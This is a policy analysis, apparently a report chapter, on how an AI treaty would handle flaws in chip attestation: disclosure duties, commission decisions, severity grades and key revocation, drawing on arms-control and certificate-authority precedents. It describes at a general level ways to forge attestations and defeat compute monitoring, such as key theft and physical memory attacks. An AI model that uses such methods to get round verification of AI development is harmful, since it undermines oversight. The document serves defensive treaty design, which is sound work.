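Each state should have to report flaws known to its intelligence services, contractors, chip makers and data centre operators. Otherwise a government could avoid reporting a flaw by leaving the knowledge with a private company. The duty should also override non-disclosure agreements and arrangements with allies. States would accept it more easily if it covered only flaws that could affect verification, since their intelligence services could then keep their other secrets. But AI chips are commercial products, and a flaw in their attestation might also help spies enter ordinary data centres, which would give intelligence services a reason to hide it. Keeping verification functions separate from the rest of the chip would reduce this conflict, though it may be expensive.

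Reports should go to a technical commission, a standing body of the parties' experts that examines implementation and equipment questions. If researchers reported only to the manufacturer, as civilian researchers often do, one state could learn of the flaw before the other. The commission should pass each report to both parties automatically, without a vote that either could block. It would also need staff to sort the reports, because AI tools could produce hundreds. The United States has a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

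A treaty could require a state to report which verification layer may be affected within 48 hours, in a short notice, and to send the technical details within a week. The 48-hour deadline matches the Chinese rule and is just inside the 56-hour breakout time. The clock should start when the state has good reason to suspect a flaw, since confirming it would be the commission's job. To prove when it discovered the flaw, the state could file a cryptographic fingerprint of its internal report. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but the commission could later check that the full report matched it.

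The public should learn of a flaw later than the parties do. Civilian researchers commonly practice coordinated disclosure, giving makers time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* reports that Anthropic did this for HAWK, one of the two algorithms in which its model had found weaknesses. A confidential period would keep smaller states, companies and criminals from using the flaw, but it would also limit independent scrutiny. Repairs can also be slow. Techdirt notes that Microsoft's engineers could not patch bugs as fast as Mythos found them. Chips are harder to fix than software. The treaty should therefore set a maximum confidential period, perhaps 90 days, and allow extensions only if both parties agree.

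Individuals need protection as well as governments. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten US state AI bills and found that none protects researchers who use AI to look for security flaws. A treaty could require each party to protect anyone who reports a verification flaw to the commission from being prosecuted, fired or sued. The protection should cover finding and reporting the flaw, but not using it to cheat. Without that limit, a state could exploit a flaw for a year and then report it to gain immunity.

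Joint testing would avoid much of the problem, because neither state would have private knowledge of a flaw to explain. Mixed teams could attack the equipment before installation and at regular intervals afterwards, using isolated computers that record every test. A tester might still memorise a discovery and take it home, but the tester's government would have to assume that a colleague from the other side had seen it too. A budget of $10 million would pay for 100 AI searches of the kind that weakened the two algorithms, at $100,000 each. That is less than 0.01% of the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues estimated for replacing 4 million chips. The commission could also offer bounties to outsiders. The bounty for the elliptic-curve seeds was only about $12,000 before a donation to charity tripled it, and it still attracted a solution after about three years. A bounty for a working flaw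 would have to be much larger to compete with what intelligence services pay.

The model can also include a penalty for concealment. If a state has a chance *q* of being caught hiding a flaw and would then suffer a penalty *F*, disclosure is the better choice when *pL* + *qF* > *V* + *S*. In the original case, with *S* at 30, *qF* would have to exceed 10, so a one-in-four chance of exposure would require a penalty above 40. The chance of exposure may be small, because proof would usually have to come from a defector, a leak or the other side's spies.

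Harsh penalties could also backfire, because a state that has kept a flaw secret for a year may decide that confessing is now too dangerous. About a quarter of the disclosed flaws that the ODNI counted in 2023 were ones the government had considered in earlier years, so late disclosures can make up a useful share of the total. An AI treaty could encourage late disclosures by reducing the penalty for a state that comes forward before anyone else reports the flaw. It could also offer an amnesty at the start, so that each party could hand over what its intelligence services already knew about the equipment.

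## Deciding whether the layer is broken and how badly

The technical commission has to check any flaw report, since the report may be mistaken or its author may have tested a prototype that neither state installed. The commission has to establish whether anyone can forge attestations, on how many chips and since when, because the parties will use its answers to decide how much of their monitoring to replace. Its members will work for two rival governments, which may want different answers.

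### What earlier commissions could decide

The United States and the Soviet Union created the first commission of this kind, the Standing Consultative Commission, in December 1972. It served the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the SALT I agreement on long-range missiles. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) that founded it required at least two sessions a year and allowed extra ones at either side's request. Each government sent its own commissioner and experts, and the commission could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

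Besides possible violations, the commission already had to consider a no-fault category, "unintended interference" with satellites and other remote monitoring. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, would have added cases in which a state impeded verification without meaning to. Two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, explained these powers in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal said the United States had raised eight compliance issues. He considered only one Soviet complaint legitimate, which was about shelters the Americans had put over their missile silos.

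The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this privacy was useful because it let the two sides clear up an odd observation before outsiders concluded that someone had violated the treaty. The negotiators had made clear, however, that no commissioner could stop the American government from publishing. Graybeal also warned that putting off a question adds to suspicion.

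The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, had a Special Verification Commission with a slightly stronger mandate than the older body. It was to "resolve" compliance questions, not only consider them, and to agree on measures to make the treaty work better. Its discussions were confidential, but documents recording the results were not, unless both sides chose otherwise. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the commission first met in June 1988, days after the treaty took effect, and needed until December to agree on its own rules. Detailed rules for inspection equipment took another year. Meanwhile, inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections under provisional procedures. An AI commission would need to have its rules and laboratory ready before the first flaw report arrived.

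The START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010 had similar bodies, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both worked confidentially and by agreement, and could resolve compliance questions and adopt measures to improve their treaties. Much of their work dealt with small, practical matters. JCIC (1996) records that the United States dropped its questions about railway spurs missing from the diagram of a Russian missile base, on the understanding that Russia would not keep inspectable items there. Such agreements depend on both governments wanting the treaty to continue. The INF treaty ended over a dispute about a Russian missile that its commission never settled, and the New START commission stopped meeting when relations collapsed.

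### The CargoScan dispute

The INF commission's most useful lesson for an AI treaty comes from a dispute over a verification machine. American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, to check that no banned SS-20 missiles came out. The factory could still build the SS-25, a larger missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans brought a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the two apart without opening each canister, by measuring the length and diameter of a missile's second stage.

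In June 1989, according to FAS, Soviet officials still had to approve the machine's documents, equipment and operating procedures before scanning could begin. The Americans installed the X-ray source the following January, and FAS says American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation and the X-ray safety rules. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about what powerful X-rays might do to a missile's solid fuel and what design secrets the images might reveal. The American site commander replied that the treaty and an agreement signed in December already authorised the X-ray machine.

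On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to park it in an inspection building and watched it together for more than a week, while the factory's fines for late delivery reached $27,000. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which fitted an SS-25, since the SS-20 has two. The Soviets then took the missile away unscanned. Two more missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection, according to FAS.

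Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the December agreement. By the end of March the scanner was being used on missiles. The dispute lasted about a month. The Americans called the issue an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which made it easier for the Soviets to compromise.

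Two features of this case would help an AI treaty. The INF Treaty already let inspectors look inside the canister instead, and the experts examined the machine on site rather than arguing in Geneva. But nobody had shown that CargoScan was faulty, so the experts only had to make an accurate machine acceptable to both sides. They could also take their time, because a missile in storage does nothing during negotiations. Delay would matter more under an AI treaty, since an average site in the example agreement could reach the training limit 13 times in a month.

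The dispute also shows why the commission should work in private. Two Washington Post columnists wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. Lifflander says the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor to play catch with the inspectors. The INF commission's compromise seems right for an AI treaty. The experts' discussions and the details of the flaw stay confidential, but the commission publishes its finding.

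### Joint testing under the Open Skies Treaty

Only American experts had declared CargoScan ready. By contrast, the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), which lets members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, has them test monitoring equipment together before anyone relies on it. Every member must be able to buy the same sensors commercially, and the cameras may show details no finer than 30 centimetres. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

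*Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer 2019) describes how the members certify a digital camera. The owner makes test flights to find the altitudes at which the camera meets the limit, then gives the other members full documentation of the sensors and software, including the test results. It demonstrates the certification procedure to them, and they meet to resolve remaining questions. During the certification itself, the owner repeats the measurements in front of them. The camera photographs black and white bars on the ground, which gives the experts a number to compare with the limit. Under a useful rule in Annex D of the treaty, a state that did not take part in a certification has no right to reject its conclusions.

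The members had practised before the treaty took effect, making more than 400 trial flights, and Germany hosted trial certifications for ten foreign aircraft. But careful testing did not prevent political delay. After Russia presented its first digital camera in 2013, American agencies worried about how much information it could gather, and the United States took eight months to sign the certificate. When Russia presented new aircraft in September 2018, the inspections lasted ten days. Every other state present signed on the last day, but the United States waited another 15 days and gave no reason. So an AI treaty needs a clear test and a rule that the result takes effect without everyone's signature.

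### A test for attestation

The commission should keep a reserve of the chips that both states use. Its staff would draw them at random from deliveries to each state and store them under both states' seals, so that neither could later say the other had supplied doctored samples. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and these could also be used for the tests.

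The person or state reporting the flaw would show a mixed team how to exploit it, and the team would try to repeat the attack. The demonstration depends on what the report claims:

- If a chip can lie about its work, the team runs a harmless training job on it while it attests that it is only serving a chatbot. The attack succeeds if the treaty's ordinary checking software accepts the statement.
- If someone can copy a chip's private key, the team works on a reserve chip for an agreed time and gives it back. The commission locks the chip away and sends out a fresh random number. If another machine returns a valid signature from that chip, the team has copied the key.
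- If someone has stolen the designer's key for approving updates, the commission writes a meaningless piece of software and asks for a signature on it. This takes minutes and needs no chip at all.

Like the bars in the Open Skies test, these results leave experts little to dispute. One success proves that forgery is possible, but the commission must test more chips to learn whether the defect is widespread. If 10 per cent of chips have the flaw, a random sample of 30 has only about a 4 per cent chance of missing it. If only 1 per cent have it, the commission must test about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

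A failed demonstration proves much less than a successful one. The team may have lacked time or skill, or the reporting state may have held back a step to protect a secret source. The commission should therefore record the flaw as "not reproduced", continue to accept attestations, and reopen the case if new evidence arrives. A state that suspects actual cheating can still make an ordinary compliance complaint.

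After a successful demonstration, the experts must work out the attack's scope. They should identify the affected devices by model, production batch and software version, and measure how much work each forgery takes. An attack can be dangerous even if each forgery takes a lot of work. Suppose an attacker needs two days in a laboratory for every chip. Preparing all 10,000 chips at an average site with 50 workbenches would take 400 days, but the attacker could prepare 1,000 chips in 40 days and use them to reach the training limit in another 23.

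The experts must also find the earliest date the attack could have worked, which may be long before anyone discovered it. Dated copies of the chip designs and every software version would let them repeat the attack on older and older versions until it fails. In the example agreement, the attack works on every version from the past 14 months.

The hardest question to answer may be whether a forgery leaves traces. The commission could find out with a blind trial. One mixed team forges attestations on half of a batch of chips, and another team, which does not know which half, tries to pick them out from the chips and their logs. If the second team does no better than guessing, the commission should assume that inspectors can't detect past forgeries either. A good score would only show that inspectors can detect forgeries made with the first team's methods.

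### Three grades of severity

The commission could then place the flaw in one of three grades. These should be based on the number of chips affected rather than the percentage, because a cheat needs so few. Running at half their peak rate, 260 H100-equivalents can reach the limit in 90 days, and they make up about 0.01 per cent of each state's capacity. The grades below use 260 as a cut-off, though negotiators might choose a stricter one.

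| Grade | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Nobody can forge attestations, or forgery is possible on fewer than 260 H100-equivalents in each state | Operators repair the devices on a fixed schedule, and attestation still counts as evidence, except from any chips open to forgery |
| Serious | Forgery is possible on 260 or more in either state, but leaves traces that inspectors can find | The commission stops relying on the affected devices until inspectors have examined them, and substitute measures begin at their sites |
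| Critical | Forgery is possible on 260 or more in either state and leaves no reliable trace | The commission stops relying on every device of that kind, the fallback clause applies at all their sites, and earlier attestations lose their value as proof from the date the attack became possible |

The flaw in the example agreement is critical. A defect that made every chip stop reporting would be minor under these definitions, because it creates no false evidence, but the parties would still lose their main source of new evidence. The fallback clause should therefore also apply whenever a large share of devices stops reporting, whatever the defect's grade.

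### When the experts disagree

The commission could decide by consensus, as its predecessors did. States accept this rule easily because it cannot bind them against their will. But a state that was exploiting the flaw could block the finding, and an unrelated dispute could also block it. Spitzer notes that a dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join paralysed the Open Skies commission from January 2011 to July 2012.

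Majority voting would not help much with two parties. If each sends five experts, a majority requires at least one expert to vote against the government that appointed them. Majority voting could work in a larger coalition, but the leading states are unlikely to let smaller ones outvote them on their own security, as the vetoes in MIRI's draft suggest.

A neutral panel could break the tie. Each state might name two experts in advance, and those four would choose a fifth from a third country. The panel would have to study chip designs that companies and governments guard closely, and many of the best-qualified people work for firms in one of the two states. The panel would be more credible on narrow technical questions, such as whether a blind trial was fair, than on whether to suspend a whole verification layer.

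An automatic default takes effect if the experts miss a deadline. Under the Open Skies Treaty, if members can't agree within three weeks on how to share out observation flights, the previous year's allocation continues. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections on that convention but reverse the default, requiring consensus for an inspection to begin.

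The better default depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *b* be the chance that the layer is broken, *M* the harm from treating a broken layer as sound, and *A* the harm from treating a sound layer as broken. Treating the layer as broken has the lower expected harm when *bM* > (1 − *b*)*A*, or equivalently when *b* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

The parties can act on weaker evidence when the consequences of declaring the layer broken are milder. Suppose *M* is 100, because the rival might secretly train a forbidden model. If a false alarm means some weeks of extra inspections, *A* might be 10, and the parties should treat the layer as broken once *b* exceeds about 9 per cent. If a false alarm means switching off the affected hardware, as MIRI's draft could require, *A* might be 60, and the threshold rises to 37.5 per cent. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million chips cost $120 billion.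 If chips last four years, leaving that many idle would cost the two states about $2.5 billion a month, not counting lost business.

The errors also differ in how easily the parties can correct them. A false alarm is visibly disruptive, so both states have a reason to keep testing until they can end it. If the commission wrongly declares the layer sound, testing may stop and cheating can continue unnoticed. But repeated false alarms tire inspectors, make operators resent the disruption, and may lead a government to dismiss the next warning even if it is real.

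These considerations favour a default of "broken", but only after a successful demonstration. Otherwise, a state could disable attestation by making a claim and instructing its experts to disagree with everyone else. The demonstration would establish that the flaw exists, so no vote would be needed. The commission would then assume the worst about any unanswered scope question and immediately apply the corresponding grade. The experts would have ten days to agree on a lower grade. If they failed, the original grade would remain in force while the neutral panel reviewed it. A state could still exaggerate the scope of a genuine flaw for a few weeks, but it would also face the substitute inspections.

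### How fast the decision must be

The closest existing timetable is in Scher and colleagues' Article XI, which allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. They adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and say that even five days may be too long. The table compares these deadlines with the earlier cases.

| Step | Time | Times an average site could reach the training limit |
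|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a concern, MIRI draft | 36 hours | 0.6 |
| Providing clarification, MIRI draft | 5 days | 2 |
| Inspecting Russia's new aircraft, Open Skies, 2018 | 10 days | 4 |
| Waiting for the American signature on them | 15 days | 6 |
| Settling the CargoScan dispute, 1990 | About 30 days | 13 |
| American delay over Russia's first digital camera | 8 months | More than 100 |

Only the 36-hour deadline is shorter than the 56-hour breakout time, and an acknowledgement is enough to meet it. The procedure also suits accusations better than shared flaws. It is meant for cases where one state has a concern and the other can explain, but when both use the same defective chip, neither may know more than the other. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to an executive council that decides by consensus and has no deadline.

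The five-day period could still serve as the deadline for the demonstration, starting when the commission receives the technical details. The CargoScan experts needed five days on site, and the Open Skies inspectors needed ten for equipment they already had documents about. Five days is therefore realistic only if the laboratory, staff and sealed chips are ready. If the technical details take a week, the demonstration five days and the experts' agreement on the scope ten, the commission would settle the grade about 22 days after the first notice. An average site could reach the limit nine times in that period, so temporary protection has to start with the notice.

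Under Article III of MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size of monitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. An AI treaty should add verification methods to that list. If a demonstration has shown that a method is broken, the emergency measures should continue past 30 days without the council's approval, until both states agree to end them.

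## Revoking and replacing compromised keys and devices

Once the commission has shown that someone can forge attestations, the verifiers must stop accepting them. They do this through revocation, which means declaring a key, certificate or device no longer trusted, either from now on or from an earlier date. Revocation can take effect within minutes, but making the chips trustworthy again may take weeks if new software is enough, and more than a year if the fault is in the silicon.

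### The chain from root key to chip

Verifiers recognise millions of chips through a hierarchy of keys. The chip maker keeps the top key, called the root key, offline and rarely uses it. The root key signs certificates for a few intermediate keys, perhaps one per factory, and each intermediate key signs a certificate for every chip made there. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. When a chip attests, it sends its certificates with its answer, and the verifier follows the signatures up to a root key it has decided to trust.

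The damage from a compromise depends on where in this chain it occurs.

| Compromised part | Attestations that become unreliable | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip's | List the chip as revoked, then replace it or give it a new key |
| An intermediate key | Those of every chip certified with it | Revoke the intermediate certificate and certify the chips again |
| The root key | Those of all the maker's chips | Remove the root from every verifier, install a new one and certify everything again |
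| The system software | Those of every chip running the faulty version | Update the software, then have each chip attest again |
| The silicon | Those of every chip of that design | Replace the chips, or guard them so that nobody can carry out the attack |

Verifiers check for revoked certificates by regularly downloading a signed list or by asking an online service about each certificate as it arrives. With both methods, they normally accept any certificate that nobody has listed as revoked. This fails when a forger may have made certificates nobody knows about, so verifiers must then accept only certificates on a list of known good ones. Under an AI treaty, this list could be built from the serial numbers that states file with their baseline declarations.

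To correct a software flaw, the maker writes and signs an update, and the operators install it and restart their chips. Each chip then attests again, and from an agreed date the verifiers reject the fingerprint of the old software. The chipmaker AMD released such an update after Google researchers found a flaw in SEV, AMD's technology for protecting customers' data on rented servers. AMD says customers can check remotely that the fix is active. But if an attacker copied a chip's key before the update, the copy may still work afterwards, so the chip needs a new key as well as new software.

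Verifiers should expect some false alarms. Nvidia warned customers that working chips could fail attestation under older driver software, because the company had permanently switched off faulty memory channels and the software did not recognise the change. If one chip in a thousand failed like this after an update, each state in the example agreement would have 2,000 failures to explain.

### Distrust from now on or from an earlier date

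The web relies on the same kind of hierarchy. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates for websites, and each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that the Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from an authority called Entrust. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, but didn't allege that anyone had stolen Entrust's keys. Chrome would reject certificates issued after 11 November 2024, more than four months after the announcement, but would accept older ones until they expired. Companies could keep trusting Entrust on their own networks.

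Apple chose a cut-off of 15 November and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose 30 November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. Each company decided only for its own products, but a website that wanted to reach users of all these products had to meet the earliest date.

A cut-off like this works only if the authority can't put a false date on a new certificate. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated certificates to get around a deadline of 1 January 2016 for abandoning an outdated signature method. It denied this until Mozilla had enough data to prove it, according to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). Mozilla then refused WoSign certificates dated after 21 October 2016. WoSign still set the dates on its own certificates, so Mozilla also warned that it would revoke the company's roots immediately and permanently if it found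 more backdating.

Browsers now rely on dates from a third party. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains how browsers can use these timestamps for both kinds of distrust. If an authority merely has a poor record, the browser picks a future date and accepts any certificate that a log stamped before then. If someone stole the authority's key on a known day, the browser picks the day before the theft. Older certificates keep working, and the thief can't backdate new ones without a false timestamp from a log.

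The hacking of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows what happens without such a record. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. An attacker used one to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The intruder controlled all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers, and the investigators found signs of tampering. The intruder could also have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. The investigators knew roughly when the break-in began but had no reliable way to tell which certificates were older, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected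 authorities.

For an AI treaty, each attestation needs an earliest and a latest possible date. The verifier's random number shows that the chip answered after the verifier sent it, and a timestamp from an independent log shows that the answer existed by a certain time. In the example agreement, attestations that a log stamped before the 14-month period remain good evidence. Without the log, someone with a stolen key could produce an attestation today and backdate it by three years. Each state might keep its own record of when attestations arrived, but its rival would have no reason to believe it. So each state should run a log, and an attestation should need a stamp from both logs. The logs must also use different keys and hardware from the chips.

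A timestamp can't validate an attestation made while forgery was possible, because it shows only when someone signed the statement, not whether the statement was true. The cut-off for accepting attestations must therefore be the date when the attack became possible.

### What civilian authorities kept running

DigiNotar found false certificates on 19 July 2011, revoked the ones it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user reported a browser warning, and the attack became public. On 1 September the investigators had DigiNotar switch to a list of known good certificates. Two days later, the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company and put its own director in charge of operations. Most browser makers that had not yet withdrawn their trust then did so.

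The Dutch state used DigiNotar certificates for its own online services. The responsible minister, Piet Hein Donner, warned that withdrawing them immediately would disrupt or block automatic communication between computers, CIO reported, so the government chose to withdraw them gradually. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its security update in the Netherlands for a week (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The government certificates were revoked on 28 September and most others on 1 November. The tax administration kept its certificates after adding other protections, and accepted the remaining risk.

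Microsoft could give the Dutch an extra week and still protect Iranian users immediately, because the people who needed time and the people under attack were in different countries. With AI chips, though, the same data centre that needs time to replace its keys could use the delay to cheat.

In 2017, Estonia had to deal with a flaw in its national identity cards. The cards' chips, made by the German company Infineon, generated keys in a way that could let an attacker calculate a private key from the public one. The flaw, which researchers called ROCA, affected about 800,000 Estonian cards, held by more than half the population, and at least a billion chips worldwide. The researchers told the Estonian authorities on 30 August. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) notes that the usual channels, including warnings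 from vendors, had failed.

The decision belonged to the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards and at first left them working. e-Governance Academy's *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?* describes how the board closed the public database of the cards' public keys, which an attacker would have needed, and how the authorities went ahead with online voting in October's local elections. In October the board still saw no reason to suspend or revoke certificates, according to Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. The board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November, 65 days after the first report.

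By then Estonia had a remedy. The chips already supported a second signature method without the flaw, and software released on 25 October let people switch to it from home or at a police service point. Designing, certifying and distributing new cards would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica. The update system had not been built for so many simultaneous users, and technical problems appeared immediately. A month after the suspension, holders had updated about 330,000 cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The rest had until 31 March 2018, after which the board would revoke their certificates permanently. Suspension was useful because holders could restore their cards with an update, whereas other countries revoked the affected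 certificates outright.

Earlier digital signatures stayed valid in Estonia because timestamps could show they were made before the flaw became known. Rival states would need a stricter cut-off than the date a flaw became known, since an intelligence service might have found it long before researchers did.

DigiCert's mass revocation of 2024 is closer to a no-fault failure. The company had left an underscore out of a code it used to check who controlled a website. Industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

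DigiCert notified its customers on the evening of 29 July. The next day a US court granted one of them, Alegeus Technologies, a temporary order prohibiting revocation. Operators of critical infrastructure also needed more time to avoid interrupting their services, according to DigiCert (2024). Less than an hour after the court order, the company extended the deadline for everyone to 120 hours. According to *DigiCert*, the company's incident report (Rowley, 2024), staff tried to separate customers with exceptional reasons from the others, but they could not handle the volume of claims and let everyone use the full extension. DigiCert finished revoking the website certificates on 3 August. Some customers had missed the warning or taken it for a phishing email, and most still replaced certificates by hand (Rowley, 2024).

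It was unclear throughout who had the authority to delay revocation. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it expected companies to follow the rules and couldn't grant exceptions, because the rules came from an industry consensus. But it also said that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the harm from revoking against the harm from waiting. One participant in the public discussion below Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterwards. That would have been hard on hospitals or banks that relied on the certificates. The argument is stronger for a treaty, because advance notice would also give a cheating state time to produce more forged statements.

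### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server steal the keys behind Intel's and AMD's attestation. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that the attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation for AI chips, which depends on Intel and AMD processors.

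The researchers told the three companies about the attack between April and August, according to CyberInsider. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its technology's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix for the same reason. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice, and says that the researchers recommended software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive.

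The makers appear not to have changed their position since. AMD's advisory lists no revisions after it was published on 28 October 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that updates to the processors' built-in software can't fix the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware. AMD has been more flexible when a fix was possible. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, although AMD considered that flaw out of scope too.

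The exclusion makes sense for the makers' usual customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company wants protection from hackers and dishonest employees, and it can rely on the cloud company's armed guards and fingerprint readers for physical security. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that stealing from customers makes no business sense for a cloud company, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

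Neither protection works when the chip's owner is the party being checked. The guards work for the state or company that would benefit from the attack, so they would let its technicians in. A government might also gain far more from a forbidden training run than a cloud company could from a customer's data, and it can imprison whistleblowers. HD Moore, a security researcher quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), told anyone hoping for private computing in untrusted data centres that "these attacks should change your mind".

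Intel plans a partial answer called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The company operating a server would sign a statement that it physically controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor would give it a new identity and invalidate old endorsements, which would help after a key theft. The necessary tools had not been released when the Ritual engineer wrote. In a treaty, a statement from the operator would be worth little, because the operator is the suspect. Joint inspectors would have to sign it instead, after watching the reset and sealing the server in a tamper-proof enclosure. Even then, they would be relying on the seals for much of the assurance that attestation was supposed to provide.

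The commission would also need much more information from the makers, because a state that can't examine a rival company's repair has little reason to trust it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how scarce specifications and proprietary design make Nvidia's system hard for outside researchers to analyse.

### Revocation between rival states

Browser makers could push Entrust's customers to switch to another certificate authority because a website loses its visitors when browsers block it. A state has no similar power over its rival. If it removes the rival's chips from its own trusted list, those chips keep running, and the state only loses the evidence they provided. The treaty therefore has to attach consequences to revocation, above all the substitute measures in the fallback clause. The commission should also maintain one trusted list for both states, so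 that neither can drop the other's chips whenever it likes.

Leaving the chips running also makes it easier to revoke keys quickly. The Dutch government, the Estonian police and DigiCert delayed revocation because it would have cut people off from services they needed. If revoking an AI chip's key changes only what verifiers accept, hospitals and businesses can keep using the chip without interruption, and the commission has no such reason to wait.

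Chip designers could easily remove this advantage. On a chip with secure boot, an update to the list of approved software could turn the chip off. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A treaty should go further and technically separate verification from enforcement, so that a revocation order can't disable hardware. The parties would then decide separately whether some chips should shut down while verification is impaired.

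The holder of the root key may be a company in the rival state. American companies design many of the leading AI chips, and Washington could press one of them to certify a machine that only imitates a declared chip. After a flaw is found, it could also delay new certificates for Chinese data centres, so that China could not prove its compliance even if it were complying. The Ritual engineer speculates that the American government could secretly compel Intel or AMD to disclose signing keys, and thinks both companies almost certainly still have the material needed to do so. Beijing would probably assume this whether or not it is true, and Washington would have the same worries about a Chinese maker such as Huawei.

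Domestic courts could also block a revocation. Alegeus got a temporary court order against a revocation that industry rules required, and a cloud company could seek a similar order against a treaty body. Each state should change its law before the treaty takes effect so that companies can claim compensation for a revocation but can't block it.

### Split root keys, spare keys and staged revocation

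Several parties can jointly control a cryptographic key by dividing it into shares and requiring a minimum number of them to produce a signature. Suppose two states hold two shares each and a neutral country holds one. If signing takes four shares, each state must contribute at least one, so either can block it. If signing takes three, one state can sign with the neutral country's help, but no country can sign alone.

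Adding a chip to the trusted list could require four key shares and removing one only three, since a wrong removal is easier to notice and correct. The commission would need separate keys for signing certificates and revocation lists. Since the makers already hold the root keys for existing chips, the commission could add its own signature to each chip's certificate when inspectors register the chip. Verifiers would then require both signatures, so a maker could no longer create a trusted chip alone.

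Split control protects only the keys at the top of the chain. It wouldn't stop an attack like TEE.fail, which takes keys from the machines themselves.

An AI chip could hold an unused second key based on different mathematics, with the public half already registered. If researchers broke one signature method, the verifiers could switch to the other within hours. Estonia avoided replacing its cards because they already supported another signature method. A thief with physical access to the chip might take both keys, so a spare on a separate device from another maker would be safer.

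After the DigiCert incident, a member of the Chrome team suggested that if a certificate authority had checked a website in three independent ways and one later proved faulty, the other two might make revocation unnecessary. Similarly, if two devices with different designs had signed every attestation, a flaw in one would leave the other's signature valid. The parties would have to pay for a second device at every server, but they might be able to continue their current checks and still rely on their old evidence.

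Staging helps much more with repairs than with withdrawing trust. The commission should suspend all the affected chips at once, as Estonia did with its cards, and revoke them permanently if operators miss a repair deadline. For a software flaw, joint teams might have to watch each site install the update and create new keys. If one team could handle 2,000 chips a day, 20 teams would need 100 days for the 400 sites in the example agreement.

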